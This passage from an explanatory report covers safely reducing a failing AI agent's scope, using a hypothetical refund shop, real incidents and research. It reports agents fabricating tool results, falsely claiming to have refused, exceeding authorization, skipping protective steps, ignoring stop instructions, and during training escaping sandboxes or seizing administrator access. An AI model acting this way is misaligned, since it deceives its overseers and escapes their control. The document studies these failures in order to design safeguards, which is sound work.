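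The bigger cost is that hurried clerks miss more bad refunds. Suppose they catch 90% when they spend two minutes on each claim and 60% when they spend one. If the faulty agent proposes 120 bad refunds an hour, the slower checks let 12 through and the hurried ones 48. Those 36 extra refunds cost the shop $1,440 an hour, whereas ten more clerks would cost $300. Bringing them in is worthwhile once the shop has confirmed a fault. After a single alarm, when the chance of a fault is 8%, the expected saving is only $119, which doesn't cover the extra wages.

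Clerks can also only handle a claim in one minute if they use the agent's draft. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Clerks who know that the agent is faulty may do the same and spend more than five minutes per claim. The shop can avoid some of this extra work by removing the agent's recommendation and keeping only the parts of its work that are still reliable, such as collecting delivery records.

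The shop can also give some claims more time than others. Suppose the simple backup program described earlier, which pays small claims when the courier confirms a lost parcel, can handle 200 of the 600 claims. Ten clerks together have 600 minutes an hour for the remaining 400. They could spend five minutes on each of the 50 riskiest and one minute on each of the other 350. This gives the most attention to the claims where a mistake would cost the most, provided the shop doesn't rely on the faulty agent to identify them.

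### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what they detect before crossing. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and staff fell behind. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended the service, had cars pull over and returned them to its depots in groups. It resumed rides the next day.

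The remote staff probably knew how to answer each question, since a dark traffic light is easy to recognise, but there were too few of them for so many questions at once. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can be enough when cars need help at different times. If all 43 needed help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

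When its fleet was smaller, Waymo chose to have its cars ask people for confirmation as a precaution. After the blackout, it said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Part of its response to the shortage of human help was therefore to give the cars more autonomy. The refund shop couldn't safely give its agent more autonomy while the agent's judgement was faulty. It should therefore plan its approval mode for the hour when every claim needs a person, because a fault or an automatic demotion may affect all claims at once.

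### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Practice is the best-supported way to prepare people to take over. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment did so one second faster. It is less clear how long this benefit lasts or whether it carries over to unfamiliar failures. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

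Varied drills may solve that problem. In a 2018 simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained ten pilots with unpredictable, changing scenarios and another ten with predictable ones. The first group later did better in a surprise failure that neither group had seen. The study was small, but it suggests the shop should vary its drills. In one week's drill the agent might approve too many claims, and in the next it might misread photographs or promise refunds that nobody has approved.

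Many people recommend regular manual work, but the evidence for it is weaker. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't practical. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigation and fault diagnosis, and van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work with the AI off. But the Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If that drop was real, working without AI on some days wasn't enough to prevent it. They may also have needed feedback on what they were missing.

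Hospitals have long kept downtime procedures, usually paper forms and printed records, for when their computers fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018) searched about 80,000 patient safety reports from US hospitals and found 76 connected with failures of electronic records. In 46% of these, staff hadn't followed the downtime procedure or the hospital didn't have one. The most common problems involved laboratory orders and results. The reports can't show how often the procedures worked, because staff file them only when something goes wrong. They suggest that a written procedure helps little unless staff know it and can find it.

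The driving studies support using sound or vibration for alerts rather than a message on a screen. There is less evidence on how much a better display helps people after the alert. Onnasch and colleagues looked for a benefit from clearer displays of what the automation was doing and found none, but they had too few studies to rule one out. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until people can no longer correct it. An agent that loses tools and carries on without telling the clerks could mislead them in the same way. The shop's alert should therefore state which functions have stopped, why, and which customers the agent has already promised money.

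The shop could start by having each of its ten clerks decide claims without the agent for half an hour per shift. This would cost $150 a day in wages and cover about 60 claims. A supervisor could include a few claims with known answers and tell the clerks afterwards what they missed. The shop would also learn whether the clerks handle 12 claims an hour before it has to rely on that figure in an emergency.

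## How do AI agents respond to losing tools or permissions?

The clerks who take over at the refund shop will probably be working alongside the agent, because most reductions in scope or autonomy leave part of it running. The agent also still has its goal. Suppose the shop has revoked its permission to issue refunds. A customer writes in about a broken vase, the agent concludes that she should get $40, and the payment system rejects the request. The agent could respond in four ways:

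- Stop and report: it tells staff that it can't pay and leaves the claim with them.
- Finish a smaller task: it collects the delivery record and photographs, drafts a recommendation and passes the claim on.
- Invent a result: it tells the customer that her money is on its way.
- Seek another route: it gives her $40 of store credit, or asks another agent that can still make payments.

*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, rewards an honest refusal, completing part of the task and explaining the rest, and a valid workaround with the remaining tools. Rewarding workarounds makes sense when a tool has broken, but less so when operators have removed it on purpose. For example, if a shop disables an agent's refund tool to limit losses, an agent that issues store credit instead still costs the shop money. A bare error message may not tell the agent whether a tool is broken or was deliberately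 removed. Most of the available tests involve broken or missing tools, so a high success rate in them isn't always a good sign for an operator trying to restrict an agent.

### Admitting failure or inventing a result

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Over 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer in 45.6%, invented a result in 17.3%, and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. The type of failure made a large difference:

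| What the tool did | Right answer | Admitted failure or gave no result | Invented a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied permission | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Demanded a login | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Reported that the item did not exist | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Returned incomplete data as if it were complete | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |

A denied permission is the closest match to a revoked tool, and most agents handled it honestly, but 15% is still a high failure rate. If the refund agent invented results for 15% of its claims, it would mislead about 90 customers an hour.

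Agents invented results most often when the failure gave them something plausible to build on. For example, one agent received only half the rows in a file, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool visibly failed, agents that retried it three or more times went on to invent results in 7% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that agents accept bad data immediately, rather than that they give up after many attempts.

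Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested the effect of the error message more directly in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and the tool never returned anything usable. With a typical company prompt, the model responded dishonestly 14.1% of the time, either stating an unsupported value or inventing a reason for refusing, such as a policy that didn't exist. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with a redaction mark. Some of these responses only passed on a useless value as if it were the answer, which is less harmful than making up a bank balance.

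When operators withdraw a tool, it should therefore return a clear error. At the strongest containment level in the *MI9* framework, an agent's tools instead return realistic but fake responses, which can mislead the agent. The refund agent could then tell customers that their money had been sent, so the shop would have to hold the agent's emails as well.

Operators can also make agents less likely to invent results. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether it had retrieved the data before it answered. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) likewise found far fewer unsupported claims when models had to follow a structured policy for reporting evidence. Kaynar and colleagues used a second, stronger model to supervise the agent, along with software that checked whether the figures in an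 answer appeared in any tool's output. This cut invented results from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. An even simpler check is for the shop to hold any email that mentions a payment until the payment system has a record of it.

Newer models do not always stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. An agent could complete one task in each pair but had a reason to stop in the other, such as a missing tool. It passed a pair only if it completed the first task and explicitly declined or asked for clarification in the second. When a tool was missing, the models passed 67% of pairs on average, with results ranging from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a tool failed partway through, the average was about 56%.

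Liu and colleagues also broke down what agents did across all eight kinds of task in which they should have stopped:

- In 59.9% of runs, they stopped and said so.
- In 17.8%, they held back from the action but didn't say that they had declined.
- In 19.7%, they carried on.
- In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused.

An agent that withholds a payment without telling staff protects the shop's money, but staff may not know that a customer is waiting. An agent that pays and then claims to have refused is worse, because staff may pay the customer again. Staff should check the payment records before relying on the agent's account.

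None of these three studies has a separate category for finishing a smaller task, although this is usually what an operator wants after a partial reduction. They measure how often agents fail to stop, but not how often they do the remaining work well.

### Seeking another route

Agents sometimes exceed their authority even when nobody has removed their tools or permissions. In the AuthorizationBench test mentioned earlier, agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina built its 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). Every task had a permitted way to finish, and the software didn't block the forbidden one. In one run, a user asked an agent to find a sales target in its workspace, but the agent searched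 elsewhere on the computer and read a private finance file.

The 19.2% figure is therefore a baseline for agents with all their tools, not a measure of how they respond to losing one. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A blocked tool would presumably be another ordinary pressure.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, its software, its reasoning effort and the kind of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since a task that prompts a question may also make the limits more obvious. But the difference is a good reason to have someone available to answer the agent's questions during a reduction. The agents asked in only about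 a third of runs, so the shop can't rely on them to ask.

An agent that finds another way to complete a task can also skip a safeguard. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database, and made that step fail temporarily. The agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 runs when failures occurred at random instead. The agents still completed the task in 39 of those 50 cases, so an operator who checked only the results would probably not have noticed the missing protection.

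Agents also went without a required protection in a third of runs with no failure, so the failure wasn't the only cause. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs in which the protective step failed, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of 36. Telling agents that the protection was missing didn't reliably help. In a further experiment, they continued with unprotected operations in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly reported the problem to them.

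If the shop stops only the fraud subagent, the main agent may keep paying claims that nobody has checked for fraud. Ma and colleagues recommend enforcing the fraud check outside the agent. For example, the shop's payment system could reject any refund without a recent check. In their test of this approach, agents lost a protection 97 times without enforcement and never in 576 runs with it. This result mostly follows from the design, as do the zeros in Ying and colleagues' experiment.

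In the same study, when the software only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks in which the protective step had failed. When the software also explained what was missing and suggested permitted ways to continue, the model safely completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. An operator who blocks one way of doing a task should therefore tell the agent which other ways are still permitted.

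### Tasks that become impossible

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had learned some of their behaviour from obstacles in training. OpenAI found that the models had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. In May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to get online through the internal package server.

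In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but none of its tools could set one. It gained administrator control of the computer and changed the time that way. The training system rewarded it for succeeding, which can make similar behaviour more likely in future.

The tests that led to the incident show the same pattern. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use it when they had more room to reason. A task that no model has solved may be very difficult rather than impossible, but either way,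 the agents had run out of permitted ways to make progress.

More reasoning can help in other situations. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents invented results 8.3 percentage points more often when they couldn't reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in overstepping between low and high reasoning effort. Perhaps extra reasoning helps an agent notice bad data, but also gives it more time to look for a way around a block.

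Removing a tool while keeping the goal can accidentally make an agent's task impossible. If the refund agent's job is to resolve every request and the shop takes away its ability to pay, it can no longer complete valid claims that require a refund. The shop should therefore narrow the goal when it removes the tool. It could tell the agent to gather the evidence, write a recommendation and pass the claim to staff. The shop's software also has to treat that handover as the end of the agent's job. If the software keeps restarting the agent until the customer has been paid, the agent still has the old goal in practice.

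Anthropic similarly advises organisations that test its models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one isn't available. It also found that training tasks that models can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the version from before that training misbehaved less. Such tasks make up a much smaller share of ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how a typical model behaves.

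Anthropic recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the block on access fails. In Anthropic's own incidents, the prompt had wrongly told Claude that it was offline, which may have led it to question whether the systems it reached were real.

The shop should therefore avoid telling the agent "You can't issue refunds." It could say instead: "Do not issue refunds or offer anything of value in their place. Pass each claim to staff." This wording also rules out store credit. The payment system should repeat the message whenever it rejects a refund, because software can drop an instruction when it summarises a long task.

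Instructions seem to make a real difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and prompt from its public products. OpenAI changed both together, so the prompt may account for only part of the drop. With 1,200 agents running, even a 1% rate would mean 12 trying to break out, so the operator still needs to revoke the permission itself.

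### Agents that carry on after a stop instruction

Sometimes operators want the agent to do nothing. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* tested 12 models in simulated jobs such as dispensing medicine and moving goods in a warehouse. After the agent was told to stop, pause or wait for review, a simulated user urged it to continue, perhaps because the work was nearly finished. According to one of the AI judges that scored the runs, the agents carried on in 12.3% of cases on average.

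Llama-3.3-70B accounts for most of that average. It carried on 91% of the time, and without it the average would be about 5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 carried on about 25% of the time, and the other ten models stayed below 10%, including three that never carried on. The benchmark counts an agent as failing if it acknowledges the pause but keeps using its tools, so an operator can't take an acknowledgment as proof that the agent has stopped.

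The same judge rated agents much worse at accepting corrections. In 84.7% of those runs, it rated the agent as having changed its behaviour too slowly, too little or only in appearance. This would be a serious problem for scope reduction, which usually requires an agent to carry on differently rather than stop. But the size of the problem is very uncertain, because the benchmark's main judge rated correction as one of the lower-risk areas, and human reviewers agreed with the main judge only 78% of the time.

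### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. Their agent's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

Suppose the agent thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is

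0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A well-informed human would allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad. Waiting for that decision is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 by letting a human control the off-switch. It doesn't need a separate rule against resisting shutdown, because the human's decision gives it information about what it is trying to achieve.

The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is certain that the action is good, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so even a tiny cost of waiting is enough to make it act. Human error also reduces the gain. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that the action is good, and suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When *p* is above one half, this is better than acting only if

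e < 1 − p

The human must therefore be wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the agent prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This is a problem if the agent is faulty, because its confidence may be part of the fault. Suppose the refund agent is 95% sure that each approval is correct, but a fifth of them are wrong, and the clerks make the wrong decision 10% of the time. With the payoffs above, the agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it would bypass the clerks even though their judgement is better than its own. Acting is actually worth 6 and waiting 7.

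Ryan Carey made a related criticism in 2018. He showed that an agent can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its designers make a mistake in specifying what people might want, leaving the agent uncertain only among the wrong possibilities.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from experience has another reason to avoid interruptions, because they can reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses this problem. In its example, a robot can either sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying boxes is more important and earns more reward, but when it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions that it's better off staying indoors, although its owners never wanted to discourage it from going outside.

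Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interferes. Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward *r* to the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

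Here *γ* determines how much future rewards count. Suppose carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting them indoors is worth 6, and an interrupted trip is worth 0. There is no reward for stepping outside, *γ* is 1, and rain interrupts half the trips. Q-learning values stepping outside at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action even when someone prevents that action. Sarsa averages the 10s and the 0s to get 5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa is too after a small change. One condition is that the agent keeps exploring, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start.

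### Applying the theory to language models

Neither result guarantees that a language model will accept a reduction in its scope or autonomy. The off-switch game assumes an agent that tries to maximise what people value and has a sensible estimate of its own uncertainty. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers and completed tasks, which may not produce either quality. Greater ability doesn't seem to produce them automatically. Liu and colleagues found that a model's success at completing one version of a task was almost unrelated to whether it stopped correctly in the other version. The game is more useful as a guide for operators, who should provide an agent that doubts its own judgement and reviewers with enough time to make good decisions.

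Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns over many interruptions. A company usually doesn't train a model while it is handling refunds, so blocking one payment won't permanently teach it to avoid blocks. But the model can still treat the block as an obstacle and try to get around it during the same task, and the proof of safe interruptibility doesn't cover that case.

The theory applies more directly to training. Developers often train agents by reinforcing whole runs that earn a high reward. If an interrupted run counts as a failure, this can favour runs that avoid interruption, much as Sarsa does with the robot. The refund shop could create this incentive after its emergency if it trains the next version of the agent on records from the incident and marks only paid claims as successes. That would penalise the agent for passing claims to staff as instructed, so the shop should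 mark a proper handover as a success too.

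## When does a reduction make the failure worse?

Reducing a failing system's scope or autonomy can do more damage than the original fault. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines 302 stopped MCAS by cutting off the electric trim, then found that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. An AI agent that loses a tool may look for a harmful workaround. A reduction can also backfire if operators misdiagnose the fault, choose the wrong safe state, rely on a fallback that can't cope, or interrupt work halfway through.

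### Removing the wrong part

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software failure that lasted about 45 minutes. One of its attempts to fix the failure made it worse. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

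The software that sent Knight's orders to the market ran on eight servers, and Knight had written new code for it. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A setting that had once activated Power Peg would now activate the new code. But a technician didn't copy the new code to the eighth server, and nobody checked.

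Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped sending them once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

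While trying to find the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Suspecting the new code was understandable, because the trouble had started on the day it went into use. But the removal left Power Peg on those servers too, and further orders activated it. If each server handled an equal share of the orders, faulty trading would have sped up eightfold. The SEC did not report how much of the loss came after the removal, but the failure cost about $10 million a minute on average.

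Knight had evidence of the actual cause. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Comparing the servers would also have shown that only the server without the new code was malfunctioning.

Knight could have stopped the faulty orders before finding the cause by disconnecting the software from the market. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to do this. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it.

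The refund shop could make a similar mistake. Suppose it runs eight copies of its agent and has just added a new fraud check. When bad refunds appear, the operators suspect the check and remove it. If the problem is that one copy never received the check, all eight will then approve bad claims. Comparing the copies' approvals over the last hour, in which each handled 75 claims, would probably identify the faulty one. At the approval rates assumed earlier, it would have approved about 68 claims and a healthy copy about 53.

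### Moving to the wrong safe state

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi also hit her and stopped briefly. It then moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

A report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi's software chose its response by the type of collision. The taxi was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to look for a place to stop in the outermost lane after a less severe side collision. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the car. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a mistake in its map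 kept the software from recognising this.

The taxi reached 7.7 mph before another automatic reduction stopped it. One wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. The taxi stopped nearly nine seconds after it hit the pedestrian. Exponent found that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, but that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

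Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but not when someone may be under the car. The software based its response on a single, incorrect judgement about where the impact had occurred. When the evidence is unclear, operators should favour the response that would do the least harm if they have misread the situation. If the car has hit a person on a city street, that usually means staying still until someone has checked under it, though staying still could be worse on a railway crossing.

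At the shop, either refusing or holding every waiting claim would protect the money. Holding is safer if the operators may be wrong about the fault, because they can release a held claim an hour later but can't take back a refusal that has already led a customer to complain to the bank.

### Relying on a fallback that can't cope

Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why the company almost never uses software fallbacks. They are hard to test because the failures that trigger them often involve many machines at once. They can fail too, and they often make an outage wider and longer. A fallback must be worse than the main system in some way, or the company would use it all the time. Because it rarely runs, its bugs can stay hidden for months or years.

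Gabrielson's example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had started to show shipping times for every product, using a database that couldn't handle all the requests. Each web server therefore kept a cache, a local store of recent answers. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide needed the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping times.

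Overload can also continue after its cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this a metastable failure and observe that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, describes how a brief problem creates a queue, and users give up waiting and resend their requests. The system keeps working at full speed, but on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found 22 such failures in public incident reports.

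A pause at the refund shop could cause one. Suppose that after the pause, the agent and staff together can handle 650 messages an hour, while customers send 600 new claims. That leaves capacity for 50 extra messages. Each hour, a quarter of the customers who are waiting write again. The queue will shrink only if

waiting customers × 0.25 < 50

which means fewer than 200 people. A 15-minute pause leaves 150 people waiting, and they send about 38 extra messages an hour, so the shop catches up. A 30-minute pause leaves 300 people, who send 75. The queue then keeps growing even though the pause is over.

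*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning some requests away, the usual remedy, often fails to address the cause. In the paper's simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step while 30 arrived, and users repeated unanswered requests every four steps. After a severe enough surge, the backlog kept growing even though arrivals had returned to 30. Making users wait longer before each retry solved the problem, but the paper recommends handling original requests before repeats as a better solution. The shop could similarly merge repeated messages from the same customer, which would let it recover without refusing any claims.

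Other engineers defend planned degradation. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Meta uses to turn off less important features when demand threatens to exceed its servers' capacity. For example, a messaging service could stop showing who is online but keep delivering messages. Developers build the off switches in advance, and software tests how much capacity each one saves and how it affects users.

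On October 27, 2022, an unexpected rise in demand for Facebook coincided with the daily peak. Operators turned off one group of features at about 6:35 am and another at about 7:15, because demand was still rising. They restored everything at about 8:00. According to Meza and colleagues, this avoided an outage and kept the main functions available to all users. They work for Meta and were evaluating their own system, but they had used it in production for three years.

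Engineers at DoorDash, a food delivery company, recommend a fallback for requests between services, so that a request succeeds whatever happens to the main path. This is too optimistic, since the fallback can also fail. But a fallback may be a good choice for something like translation, one of the company's examples, if an older translation is available and using it adds no load elsewhere.

Meta's approach works well when operators can turn off a function that doesn't need a replacement, because this reduces the total work. Gabrielson's warning applies when a substitute must take over the work, especially one that rarely runs or that other systems depend on. Meta's system was also healthy but had too many users, so its operators didn't have to work out which feature was faulty.

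The shop's staff are the kind of fallback Gabrielson warns about, because they take on the agent's work and there may not be enough of them. But he accepts that some fallbacks are essential, and recommends using those as often as possible in normal operation. The shop's clerks should therefore occasionally handle a full hour's load, in addition to their daily half-hour of practice.

### Interrupting work halfway through

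Suppose the shop revokes the refund agent's payment tool after the agent has told a customer that her money is on its way, but before it has paid her. Other customers are probably in the same position. At ten claims a minute and three minutes per claim, the agent has about 30 in progress. Suppose it has promised payment on ten of these but not yet paid, and that it wrongly approves a fifth of all claims.

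The shop could drain the agent, letting it finish its current tasks but giving it no new ones. Cruise used draining for minor faults in its taxis' safety systems. A taxi could complete its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and then return for repair without taking another passenger. At the shop, draining would avoid broken promises but let the faulty agent make 30 more decisions. About six would be wrong, costing $240.

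Alternatively, the shop could block payments immediately, have staff decide the 20 claims where the agent has made no promise, and pay the ten promised refunds without checking them. The staff would need 100 minutes, which costs $50, and about two of the promised refunds would be wrong, costing another $80. The total is $130, so blocking payments is better here. Draining would be cheaper if the agent were wrong on fewer than about 6% of claims. It would also be better for a task that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database.

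A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that lets it resume from that point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use. But as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, software can only partly undo what an agent has done to the outside world. The refund agent's email would stay in the customer's inbox, and the restored agent might write to her again.

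Restoring an old copy can also destroy good work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file removed both the agent's change and the other person's. A method that merged the versions kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Likewise, if the shop restored its order database to its state at noon, it would lose every order placed since then. It should use the checkpoint to identify which claims were in progress, and leave the database alone.

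A compensating action offsets something that the system can't simply erase. In a design called the saga pattern, described in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each step of a long task has a matching action that reverses its effects. If the task fails, software runs the matching actions for the completed steps. The refund agent's steps might look like this:

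| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark | Nothing, if nobody has acted on it |
| Email the customer a promise | Pay her, or send a correction | She has read the promise and may have spent the money |
| Pay the refund | Charge her card | The charge may fail, and she may complain |

The simplest way to compensate the customer who was promised money but hasn't received it is to pay her. The shop should first ask the payment company whether it has already accepted a payment for her claim, to avoid paying her twice.

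### Can AI agents undo their work?

Agents often repeat an action when they don't know whether it worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated services that completed a change but lost the confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Among runs where the agent could do the task normally, it recovered from the lost confirmation in only 47%. With simple retrying, agents duplicated the action in 53% of trials, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 66%.

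The researchers also varied when the failure occurred. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered on four tasks they could normally complete.

| When the failure occurred | Retry at once | Check what happened, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

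Checking helped most after the change was complete. When the change was only partly complete, checking solved just one of the four tasks, because the agents often couldn't see the partial change or had no way to repair it. In a further test with 12 tasks, every service recognised and ignored repeated requests, and the agents recovered in 97% of cases without duplicating anything. The shop could get this protection by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment company reject any reference it has already used.

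These were technical failures rather than deliberate reductions, and an agent without its payment tool can't retry a payment. But the staff or replacement agent taking over could make the same mistake. The results also suggest making a reduction between changes, as long as the wait is short.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that, like *Cordon*, holds back irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. In one test, the system released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. In simulated retail work where 30% of tool calls failed, agents using Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving errors behind. A checkpoint-based method did about as well, at 53%, while six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. Atomix depends on developers correctly labelling the actions that can't be undone.

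This labelling is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the least reversible class, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. But when one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, he agreed with only 75. Where he disagreed, he usually considered the action harder to reverse than originally rated.

*CoAgent* (2026) requires developers to plan, when they build a tool, how to reverse its changes. Before making a change, the tool saves whatever it will need to undo that change. Developers mark payments and external emails as unrecoverable, and the software delays these actions until agents with priority have finished. Such precautions are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, and very few of those dealt with effects outside the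 agent.

### Checks before a reduction

An operator can ask one question about each of the ways a reduction can backfire:

1. To avoid a wrong diagnosis, does the suspected part fail where it is running and not where it is absent? If there isn't time to compare, cut off the harmful action itself, or remove the part from one copy and watch the result.
2. To avoid a wrong safe state, what will happen if the current understanding of the situation is mistaken? Prefer a state that people can leave again without lasting harm.
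3. To avoid overloading the fallback, when did it last handle this much work, and what else depends on it? If nobody knows, transfer a small share of the work first.
4. To avoid stranding unfinished work, which tasks are in progress, and what has the system already promised or changed? Decide who will finish each one before removing the tool it needs.

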